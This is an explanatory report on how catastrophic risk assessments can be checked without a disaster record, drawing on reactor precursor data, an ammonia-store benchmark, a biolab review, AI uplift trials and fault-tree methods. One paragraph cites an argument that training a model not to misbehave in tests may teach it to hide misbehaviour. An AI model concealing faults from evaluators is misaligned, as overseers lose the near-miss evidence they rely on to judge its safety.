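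The Shuttle's history partly confirms the defence. The retrospective estimate of risk fell by about 40% after the redesign that followed Challenger, and by about 35% after Columbia. But Hamlin found that the risk had not improved appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had identified what was causing it. In the late 1990s, NASA changed how it applied foam to the external tank, to comply with a directive against using Freon. As a result, more debris struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. Columbia was lost after foam from the tank punctured the edge of a wing.

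Other rockets also became more reliable with experience. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 launch systems from 1957 to 1999 and found that about 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with about 7% of launches over the long run. Engineers could reduce the failure rate because they could build another rocket after losing one.

### Catastrophes that leave no record

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) considers past statistics too sparse to be a good indicator of risk, even for ordinary major accidents. The problem is worse for global catastrophes because there is only one world to observe. Nuclear reactors together add hundreds of reactor-years of experience each calendar year, whereas the world adds only one year of evidence about global catastrophes, apart from near misses. By the rule of three, some eighty years without a global nuclear war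 rule out only risks above about 1 in 27 a year. Showing in the same way that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without such a war.

The Poisson test also assumes that the accident rate stays constant from year to year, which was already doubtful for reactors that changed over decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, and people then give the new models tasks and permissions that the old ones never had. A year without disaster from one generation of systems is therefore weak evidence about the next. The defence that accidents lead to improvements also fails for a disaster that ends civilisation, because nobody could improve the technology afterwards.

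The worst catastrophes pose a further difficulty, called the survivorship problem, because only survivors can look back. If 500 planets each faced a 10% risk of extinction every year, and another 500 faced a risk of 1 in 10,000, about 3 planets in the first group and 498 in the second would still have inhabitants after fifty years. The survivors in both groups would look back on fifty years without a catastrophe. Because they would see a clean record whatever the risk had been, they cannot use it to estimate that risk as a reactor operator can.

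The survivors in the example should still feel reassured, since nearly all of them live on safe planets. They can draw this conclusion because we know that the two kinds of planet were equally common at the start and can treat an inhabitant as a random draw from the survivors. We know no such proportions for the Earth, and philosophers disagree about whether people may reason as if they were random survivors. The problem shrinks as the number of survivors grows; a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it.

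## Testing a method when the catastrophe has never happened

Without accidents to count, people can test a risk assessment method indirectly. They can study near misses, have several teams assess the same plant, bring in outside reviewers, test parts of the method by experiment, or vary the inputs to see how the result changes. These checks are much better at showing that a method is bad than at confirming that it is good.

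### Near misses

American light-water reactors have had one core melt, but their diesel generators and grid connections fail every year. A precursor is an event like these that would have led to core damage if further safeguards had failed. In 1978, a review group urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study such events. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

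Analysts start with the event reports that plant operators file and with the findings of inspectors. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the chance that core damage would have followed, given everything that had already failed. If equipment was merely out of order for a time, they calculate how much this added to the probability of core damage. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if either figure reaches one in a million. For broken equipment, the calculation is roughly

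ΔP ≈ (r₁ − r₀) × t

where r₀ is the plant's normal rate of core damage, r₁ is the rate with the equipment broken, and t is how long it stayed broken. Suppose a failed generator doubles the rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, and nobody repairs it for 94 days. The added probability is 0.00005 × 94/365, or about 1 in 78,000, well above the threshold.

How long an event lasts can matter more than how alarming it sounds. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while the backup system was down for maintenance, which left two cooling systems unavailable. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event did not count as a precursor. Analysts did count a faulty ventilation controller in a generator room at the Catawba plant, which went uncorrected for 274 days. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025)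 describes both cases. Of the 165 event reports from 2024, analysts examined 24 closely and found nine precursors. They added a tenth for which the plant's operator had filed no report.

Adding up the probabilities gives an expected number of accidents, which we can compare with a prediction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives counts for 1969 to 2005. Out of 63,005 events and conditions, 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold. Of these, 26 had a probability above 1 in 1,000, five above 1 in 100, and three above 1 in 10, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. If we assign every event the lowest probability in its range, the total is about 0.36 expected accidents. The Reactor Safety Study's rate of 1 in 20,000 implies only about 0.2 over all 3,840 reactor-years of the American record. Like the accidents, the near misses therefore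 suggest that the 1975 figure was somewhat too low. But three events contribute more than four fifths of the 0.36, so the total depends heavily on whether those three were analyzed correctly.

The same concentration appears in recent years. Hunter lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The total of 74 is the lowest for any ten-year period of the programme, and Hunter takes the lack of any rising trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight works. But because most of the events counted are minor, the count can stay flat or fall while the risk rises.

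Precursor analysis is also partly circular. Event reports show which equipment failed, but analysts estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too by using a probabilistic model of the plant, which is the kind of method under test. An analyst who believed that an aircraft's three hydraulic systems failed independently would have treated the loss of one as a minor event. Analysts can use near misses to correct the estimated rates of common failures, but near misses are weak evidence about combinations of failures nobody has seen.

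To use this check on AI, assessors would need a record of near misses and a model of the safeguards that remained, neither of which is well developed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that possible precursors of an AI catastrophe are poorly documented. Some participants wanted a neutral body to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation, because companies hesitate to give such information directly to a regulator.

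Some near misses may also be invisible. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an opinion piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. The author argues that training a model not to misbehave in tests may also teach it to conceal misbehaviour, which turns evident failures into hidden ones. If so, developers would record fewer near misses without any gain in safety.

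### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Another check is to have several competent teams assess the same plant and compare their results. European researchers have done this repeatedly with chemical and other industrial systems. One such benchmark exercise, recorded in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, set out to measure how uncertain assessments of an ammonia store were and why. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) summarises the best-documented exercise, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001.

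Seven teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, assessed a real ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams had the same documents and could visit the site once and question the staff, but each used its own methods. Six calculated probabilities, and the seventh counted how many independent failures an accident would require.

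In the first round, the six estimates for a single accident differed by factors of up to about 25,000. Some of this variation came from misunderstandings, since the teams had assumed different pipe lengths and numbers of deliveries. The organisers fixed these assumptions and asked for new estimates. The table shows the highest estimate of yearly frequency divided by the lowest, before and after this change.

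| Accident | First round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture or disconnection of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Rupture or disconnection of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as one to two orders of magnitude except for the truck arm, but this understates the spread in their own figures for the ship arm and the truck tank. Most of the disagreement about the pipes disappeared, while disagreement about the truck tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

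The estimates of harm also varied widely. The planners measured harm by the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of the people exposed. For a ruptured pressurised tank, the estimates ran from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ruptured ship's tank, they ran from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because the teams' estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%. The teams even disagreed about what a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one modelled the loss of 40% of the roof.

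If two estimates differ by a factor F, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √F or more. For the truck arm, at least one estimate was therefore wrong by a factor of at least 118. For the ship arm, at most three of the six teams can have been within a factor of three of the truth. As Rae and Alexander note, agreement between experts is a prerequisite for accuracy.

But disagreement does not show who is wrong. For the truck arm, five teams gave fairly similar estimates and one gave a far higher estimate. That team had considered accidental movement of the truck and badly connected flanges, and had guessed at both because there were no data. Its guesses may have been much too pessimistic, or the other teams may have underestimated the most common ways for a hose to come loose.

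Agreement between teams is not always good evidence either. Two teams gave the same frequency for the ship arm, 4.8 in 10,000 a year, because both multiplied a generic failure rate of 6 in 100,000 per ship by eight ships. If that rate was wrong, both estimates were wrong.

The teams agreed more about how the dangers ranked than about how large they were. In the first round, all six teams that calculated probabilities put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and they largely agreed on the most likely ones. The seventh team counted barriers without considering how strong they were. It put the tank rupture among the most likely accidents because only one or two barriers had to fail for it to happen.

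How much the differences mattered depended on the decision. A planner who banned houses wherever a resident's yearly risk of death exceeded 1 in 100,000 would have drawn a zone with an average radius of 125 metres using one team's results and 1,310 metres using another's. With a limit of 1 in a million, the range narrowed to between 820 and 1,676 metres. Every team that calculated the risk of accidents that kill many people at once found the plant above the Dutch limit, but the organisers had made agreement easy by inventing a dense population nearby.

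Comparing teams' results can also show whether analysts know how uncertain they are. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A reader who saw only one team's report would have been far too confident in it.

A benchmark is more informative when the answers can be compared with measurements. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, a comparison that ran from 2021 to 2024, had 21 teams model ammonia releases from field experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, in which sensors had recorded the concentrations. Such data show how far each model is from reality as well as from the other models. They cover only how the gas spreads, not how often a tank will burst.

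### Reviewing the Kansas laboratory

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas, is a US government laboratory for dangerous animal diseases such as foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among cattle and pigs. Congress withheld the money to build it until the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had assessed the risk of a pathogen escaping and the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reviewed the assessment.

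The first assessment, in 2010, implied a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory during its 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) warned that the true risk could be significantly higher. DHS had left out the daily cleaning of the rooms for large animals and had not accounted for the nearby veterinary clinics and football stadium.

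Congress ordered a new assessment, and in 2012 DHS reported a 50-year probability of 0.11%. The earlier 70% was the chance of an outbreak from the two most dangerous routes alone, contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection. The new figure was the chance of any accidental release from 142 kinds of event, whether or not an animal then caught the disease. Since an outbreak requires a release, a like-for-like comparison would show an even bigger fall. In yearly terms, the estimate went from about 1 in 42 to 1 in 46,000.

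In *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, the last chapter of their second report, the National Research Council's reviewers explained why they did not believe the new figure. They accepted that better building plans might account for part of the fall, and they found the methods generally appropriate, but they objected to the assumptions. DHS's analysts had treated all events as independent, underestimated how much infectious material could get out, and used very low rates of human error. In at least one pathway, they assumed with little justification that the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers elsewhere.

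Small biases of this kind multiply. If a release requires four things to go wrong, and an analyst underestimates the probability of each by a factor of ten, the final figure is 10,000 times too low. DHS had nevertheless described its values as conservative.

In 2010, DHS had considered human error the most likely cause of a release, and the reviewers had agreed. In 2012, DHS estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to cause a release than the laboratory's ordinary operations. Combined with DHS's estimate of the total probability of a release, this implies that mistakes and equipment failures in daily work would let the virus out about once in a million years.

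The reviewers thought DHS had exaggerated the danger from earthquakes, because it used a measure of shaking that matters more for tall buildings than for a low laboratory. But correcting the human error rates would have raised the estimate, and the reviewers judged that DHS had underestimated the risk overall. They gave no figure of their own.

Outside reviewers can find a missing pathway or an unsupported number without waiting for an accident, but this does not usually tell them the true risk. The Council's reviewers also relied on a general impression that risks so small were "inconsistent with most modern, complex industrial systems". That impression was a sensible reason for suspicion, but it was not a measurement, and there were too few similar laboratories to provide one. In many places the reviewers could not verify DHS's results because the analysts had presented their data and methods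 unevenly. The reviewers also said that a poor assessment did not imply a poorly designed laboratory.

A review can also be limited by its terms of reference. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), both of DHS's assessments excluded terrorism and other malicious acts. Operating experience will not test these assessments soon. The laboratory opened in 2023, but the trade publication Farms.com reported in *Agricultural Biodefense Infrastructure Faces Delays in High-Risk Pathogen Research* (2026) that it was still not equipped for some of the most dangerous pathogens it was meant to study.

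Jackson and colleagues report similar concerns about AI. Their participants warned that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Some thought developers should produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them with independent information.

### Trials of uplift

Assessors can sometimes run an experiment on one step of a catastrophe, even though they can't stage the whole event. In AI risk assessment, the main example is the uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign people, usually novices, to attempt a task with or without an AI model. The uplift is the difference in success between the two groups. Jackson and colleagues note that developers and outside evaluators already run uplift studies to judge how a new model would change the threat. In one type, novice hackers get unrestricted access to a model and try to complete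 a challenge.

Such trials test a component of a risk model. Suppose a model assumes that AI help doubles a novice's chance of completing one stage of a cyberattack, from 10% to 20%. A trial can check this estimate, provided that researchers compare the trial's result with it before putting the result into the model, since an estimate taken from a trial can't be tested against the same trial.

The trial has to be large enough. If 8 of 80 people succeed without the model and 16 of 80 succeed with it, the difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the model may make no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 10% to 20%, the trial would need about 200 people in each group. Even if none of the 80 people with the model succeeded, the true success rate could still be nearly 4% by the rule of three, and at that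 rate a hundred attackers would succeed about four times.

Even a large trial leaves much of the chain of events leading to a catastrophe untested. It does not show how many people would attempt an attack, what defenders would do, or how much damage would follow. Volunteers may lack the time, money and motivation of real attackers. Researchers also have to replace dangerous biological tasks with harmless substitutes. The result applies only to the models in the trial.

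Combining the tested steps creates a further problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being good enough for each of three stages. Its chance of being good enough for all three is 12.5% if the three chances are independent, but 50% if one underlying ability determines them all. Evaluators who test each stage separately could therefore estimate every stage's chance correctly and still get the overall chance wrong by a factor of four.

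Uplift trials are still valuable, partly because estimating uplift from real crimes is becoming less feasible. Those estimates depend on knowing how well criminals do without AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect this to become harder to observe as attackers adopt AI in ways that leave no obvious trace. Recruited volunteers may then be the only reliable comparison group.

### Changing the inputs and replaying the past

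Sensitivity analysis requires no new data. Analysts change one or more inputs within plausible limits and see how much the result changes. Errors matter little in inputs that barely affect the result, so analysts can look for better evidence on the inputs that affect it most. In the ASSURANCE exercise, a sensitivity analysis would have immediately shown that one team's high figure for the truck arm depended almost entirely on three guesses. One of the Council's main complaints about the Kansas assessment was that it lacked a thorough sensitivity analysis, so nobody could tell how much the optimistic assumptions had changed the result.

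Participants in the 2026 workshop also suggested checking whether inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. Importance can be measured with the Shapley value, which divides responsibility for a result among the inputs by averaging what each contributes in every possible combination. A stable order indicates that the risk model is coherent, but the model could still be wrong because this check can't detect scenarios it leaves out.

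In back-testing, analysts give the method only the information available at some past date and compare its forecast with what happened next. Insurers can check flood models against flood records in this way. For AI, the obvious candidates are common harms such as cybercrime, but Jackson and colleagues describe serious gaps in the data. Estimates of damage differ greatly between sources, and incident records seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Analysts must also keep later knowledge out of the test, and NASA did not do this with its 2009 model of the Shuttle, which it built after both accidents. Even a method that predicts ordinary fraud well may fail on an attack a thousand times larger.

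A reassuring answer is worth little unless the method would have given a different one had the risk been higher. Bayes' theorem makes this exact:

odds of safety after the assessment = odds before × P(reassuring result | safe) / P(reassuring result | dangerous)

Suppose a method rates 95% of safe systems as safe, but also 90% of dangerous ones. If a system had a 50% chance of being safe before the assessment, a safe rating raises that chance to only 51%. If the method rated just 10% of dangerous systems as safe, the same rating would raise it to 90%.

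Several methods in this section partly fail this test. DHS's analysts assumed that any tornado above a certain wind speed would release all the available virus, and they ignored the plans for strengthening the building, so their tornado estimate would have been the same for a much weaker laboratory. The ASSURANCE team that counted barriers would have given the same answer if every barrier had been flimsy. People can look for such faults by removing a safeguard from the description of a plant, or adding a known hazard, and asking assessors who do not know about the change to repeat their work. If the estimate does not change, they have evidence of a fault in the method without needing an accident to reveal it.

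### Are partial checks enough?

The workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not settle this question. A risk model that nobody has compared with outcomes can't be shown to be valid, but waiting for the outcomes would defeat its purpose. Those who favour using risk models anyway argue that the models are meant to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, which doesn't require perfect prediction. Others worry that without agreed standards of validation, analysts will combine many doubtful sources into "risk models of dubious value".

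Participants disagreed about how complex a risk model should be. A detailed model can represent more of what might happen, but it needs more inputs and more assumptions about how they depend on one another. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. Most current models of AI risk assume that the inputs are independent. Many participants doubted that the available data justified more detail, and preferred rough estimates that could at least get the order of magnitude right.

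Another proposal was to build several risk models with different assumptions and compare their results. If the results agree, confidence should increase, and if they disagree, the comparison shows which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues add that models with very different estimates of the damage may still agree on which safety measure would help most. They cite weather forecasting, where combining models has improved predictions. But forecasters can check their models against the weather every day and weight each one by its past success. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, and they may agree for the same reason that two of the ASSURANCE teams did.

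The idea that risk rankings are more trustworthy than estimates of a risk's size has better support, since the ASSURANCE teams agreed far more about the order of the accidents than about their frequencies. This suggests that the standard of proof should depend on how an assessment will be used. A company may need only a rough ranking to decide which of three safeguards to pay for first, and partial checks can be enough for that, but it needs the size of a risk to claim that the risk is below some limit. Rae and Alexander similarly argue that accuracy doesn't matter when people treat a risk assessment as a record of how they reached a decision, but that the estimate has to describe the risk correctly if anyone uses it to decide whether more safety measures are necessary.

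One modest proposal from the workshop would help in either case. The people who maintain a risk model should keep a list of its assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident they are in it, and revise the model when an assumption fails. A much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack would prompt a revision, even if none was scheduled.

Such a list can only contain assumptions that somebody has noticed. Workshop participants thought that many current methods produce lower bounds on risk, because analysts can study only a few of the ways things could go wrong. Showing that a risk is below a limit requires an upper bound, and checking the chosen scenarios more carefully does not provide one.

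## Using established probabilistic methods

When a risk assessment can't be checked as a whole against events, it helps to build it from steps that people have checked elsewhere. Engineers have applied the standard techniques of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to many kinds of machine, and critics have had decades to look for mistakes in these techniques. Analysts who use them on a new danger still have to ask whether the methods suit the case and whether the input numbers are right. If they invent a formula instead, the formula itself may also be wrong.

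A method can be "established" because it is mathematically coherent, meaning that its results follow from the rules of probability, or because someone has shown that it improves estimates. It can meet either standard without the other. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) points out that simple sums of weighted indicators can outperform intuition if someone has checked their predictions against reality, even though they have no probability theory behind them. The drug company's scoring sheet for outsourcing had the same form, but nobody had checked it this way. Conversely, a coherent calculation can be badly wrong, because we can use the rules of probability to combine two failure rates but not to find out whether either rate is correct.

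### Three pumps and a tank

Suppose a chemical plant has a tank that must stay cool. A power cut stops the main cooling, and three battery-powered backup pumps should then start. One working pump is enough to cool the tank. A pump fails if its motor doesn't start, which happens 6 times in 1,000 attempts, or if its valve sticks, which happens 4 times in 1,000.

To draw a fault tree, analysts begin with the unwanted event, here "no backup cooling", and work backwards to its causes. All three pumps must fail, so an AND gate joins their failures. Either a bad motor or a stuck valve is enough to disable a pump, so an OR gate joins those two causes below each pump. The OR gate gives

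P(one pump fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.006) × (1 − 0.004) ≈ 0.01

At the AND gate, analysts multiply the three probabilities: 0.01³ is one in a million.

That multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Pumps from the same factory, in the same room, under the care of the same mechanic probably don't. A common cause failure, like the one that disabled all three hydraulic systems on flight 232, could stop them all at once. The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which the NRC describes in its handbook for assessing events at nuclear plants. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that disables the whole group. If β is 5%, then

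P(all three fail) ≈ (0.95 × 0.01)³ + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000009 + 0.0005

The total is about 5 in 10,000, or 500 times the figure for independent pumps. Almost all of it comes from the shared failures, so a fourth identical pump would hardly help. If failures were assumed to be independent, the fourth pump would seem to make the system another hundred times safer. Buying one pump from a different maker and putting it in a different room might help more, because it could reduce β.

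The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables all three pumps, when it may disable only two. The NRC's plant models instead use alpha factors, which are the fractions of failure events that disable exactly one, two or three components. If 3% of events disable two pumps and 2% disable all three, the handbook's formula gives a probability of about 2 in 10,000 of losing all three. The handbook still recommends the beta factor when data are scarce.

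Researchers estimate these fractions for American reactors from plant records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1% for two pumps failing together in one class of motor-driven pumps, and about 3.5% for failures with environmental causes, such as debris or heat. The records contain 164 common cause failures from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that the shortage of failures will make future estimates harder.

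Assessors of a new technology don't have such records and must borrow or guess β. In the pump example, the answer is nearly proportional to β, so a tenfold error in β produces about a tenfold error in the answer. Leaving β out amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is no more cautious.

### From the power cut to the release

An event tree runs forwards in time. Analysts start with an initiating event, add a branch for each safeguard that may work or fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose the plant has a power cut every two years on average. If all three pumps fail, an operator can still flood the tank with cold water, and does so in time in nine cases out of ten. Using the beta-factor result for the pumps, the tree has three paths:

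| Backup pumps | Operator | Outcome | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one starts | Not needed | No harm | Once in 2 years |
| All fail | Floods the tank in time | Ruined batch | Once in 4,400 years |
| All fail | Too late | Toxic release | Once in 40,000 years |

If the analysts had treated the pumps as independent, they would have expected a toxic release once in 20 million years. Every probability in the tree also has to be conditional on the earlier events on that path. An operator who succeeds nine times out of ten in daytime drills may do much worse in a dark building after three pumps have failed.

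Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to carry uncertainty about the inputs through to the result. Suppose the analysts are 90% confident that each of three inputs (the pumps' failure rate, β and the operator's error rate) is within a factor of three of their best estimate. A computer draws a random value for each input from its probability distribution, calculates the frequency of a release, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. If the distributions are log-normal, meaning symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of the results run from about one release in 270,000 years to one in 6,000. The median is one in 40,000 years, and the mean frequency is about twice as high, one in 20,000 years, because a few very high frequencies pull it up.

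Combining the worst value of each input would give one release in about 1,500 years. The simulated range is narrower because three independent inputs are rarely all near their worst values at once. But if the same optimistic engineer supplied all three estimates, they may all be too low. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the 90% range would extend to one in 1,500 years, and running the simulation more times would not reveal this.

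A Bayesian network can represent such a hidden connection. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each item. Suppose one plant in ten has poor maintenance, and each pump fails 7.3% of the time at these plants and 0.3% of the time elsewhere. Averaged over all plants, a pump still fails once in 100 demands. If the pumps fail independently once we know how good the maintenance is, then

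P(all three fail) = 0.1 × 0.073³ + 0.9 × 0.003³ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 26,000. Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. If one pump fails a test, the probability that the plant has poor maintenance rises from 10% to 73%, by Bayes' theorem. The chance that the other two pumps would both fail rises from about 1 in 1,850 to 1 in 260.

The network and the beta-factor model give similar probabilities for pairs of pumps. When one pump has failed, the chance that a particular other pump has also failed is 5.4% in the network and 5.9% in the beta-factor model. Both models are established and both calculations are correct, but the probability of losing all three pumps is 13 times higher in the beta-factor model. Even good records of single and double failures could therefore leave the probability of the worst case very uncertain.

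### Risk matrices and weighted scores

Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid with categories of probability on one axis and categories of severity on the other, where the colour of each cell gives the risk rating. National and international standards have encouraged its use, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. It also showed that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

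Here is a version of Cox's simplest example. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each scale into "low" and "high" at 0.5. Two lows make a low risk, two highs make a high risk, and a mixture makes a medium one. Suppose the worse hazards are also the rarer ones, so that probability and severity always add up to 0.75. Measure each risk by probability times severity:

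| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

Hazard B is four times as large but gets the lower rating. In this example, every hazard rated low is larger than every hazard rated medium. A coin toss would correctly rank half of the pairs of low and medium hazards, which is why Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". The pattern is also common in practice, because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents, which makes them rare.

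Choosing the colours more carefully helps only partly. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains three modest conditions that Cox proposed. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A small increase in probability and severity shouldn't turn green directly into red. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least for red and green. Only one pattern for a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all three conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

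Errors remain even then, because risks of equal size lie along a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of cells are horizontal and vertical. If the matrix divides both scales into thirds, a hazard with probability 0.3 and severity 1 has a risk of 0.3 and is green, while one with 0.35 for both has a risk of 0.12 and is yellow. The bottom row is the most worrying for catastrophes, because every improbable hazard is green, however severe. Logarithmic scales, on which each step is ten times the last, avoid that result, but a single cell then covers risks that differ by up to a factor of 100.

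Cox's argument relies on measuring risk as probability times severity, which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. An organisation could reasonably give disasters extra weight, but it would then have to state the weights and colour its matrix to match, and few seem to do this. According to JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, most of the papers examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, and some red cells represented less risk than yellow ones.

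Weighted scores have a similar weakness because they replace quantities with a few coarse levels. If the lowest likelihood score means "less than once in 1,000 years", the tank would get that score whether its pumps failed independently or together, even though the two calculations differ 500-fold.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for such errors with real hazards by applying a matrix to 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. The more severe infections were rarer, as in Cox's example, but the matrix put the real infections in a sensible order. A risk rated medium was smaller than one rated low only after the researchers added four invented data points, based on a curve fitted to the real ones. However, risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers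 concluded that organisations should keep using matrices but shouldn't let them determine decisions. The evidence is limited because it covers one small group of hazards and the researchers assigned the severity values by judgement.

Defenders of matrices mainly argue that they are easy to use and help people discuss risks. The international standard for risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists ease of use and rapid ranking as strengths, but warns that different raters often disagree. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends that AI developers use matrices to compare risks and set priorities. A matrix may well get engineers and managers to discuss a danger they would otherwise have ignored. But they could have the same discussion about rough numerical ranges, and then add the numbers up. As the standard acknowledges,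 a matrix's colours can't be added, so it can't show whether fifty green risks together amount to an unacceptable one.

### How reviewers judged the Reactor Safety Study

PRA was also unproven at first. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first assessment of its kind, and its sponsors were nervous. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" asked Stephen Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been very inconsistent. The NRC nevertheless announced the results with great confidence. In its press release, it put the chance that a reactor accident would fatally injure a person living near a plant at one in five billion a year.

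After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the fault-tree and event-tree method "sound" and recommended using it more widely. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the estimate's uncertainty. The study had claimed accuracy within a factor of five, which the reviewers thought was too narrow a range, though they didn't offer another.

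Their harshest criticism concerned a formula that the study's analysts had invented for common cause failures. The analysts wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail. One rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods were independent, the chance of losing all three was 10⁻¹². If every hundredth failure of one rod involved all of them, it was 10⁻⁶. The analysts treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took the geometric mean:

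√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and the analysts had no reason to assume that the true value lay halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic mean of the bounds would have been about 500 times higher. The reviewers preferred to give only the upper and lower bounds in such cases, provided they were narrow enough to be useful.

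The analysts also misapplied standard formulas. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many of its controls, and four important relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because they had used up their shared supply of compressed air. The study's analysts instead assumed that the valves had failed at random, with an average lifetime of five and a half hours. They applied the exponential formula, which describes random failures, and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would fail even sooner. By the same reasoning, the reviewers noted, a car that runs out of fuel after 250 miles on a full tank would have about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

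The analysts also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to a hundred without allowing for the uncertainty this added. One of the two had an automatic pump switch that cut the calculated chance of a meltdown after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten, and many other reactors didn't have that switch.

Understating the uncertainty also made the risk look smaller. The study reported medians, which some readers mistook for means. For a log-normal distribution with a 90% range of a factor of five each way, the mean is about 1.6 times the median. If the true range were a factor of 20 each way, the mean would be more than five times the median. The expected number of accidents depends on the mean, so even if the median were right, readers could expect far too few accidents.

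Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the Lewis review with earlier reviews for the electricity industry, found the study too pessimistic. It concluded that the study's mean was probably 12 times too high and that the error bars were 13 times too small. The accidents since then suggest that the reviewers were right about the error bars, but that the industry's analysts were wrong that the mean was too high.

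In January 1979, the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings. The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the agency withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's Executive Summary and no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. The agency still supported wider use of PRA. Its staff could use it to compare accident sequences, but not to estimate a subsystem's absolute failure rate without adequate data.

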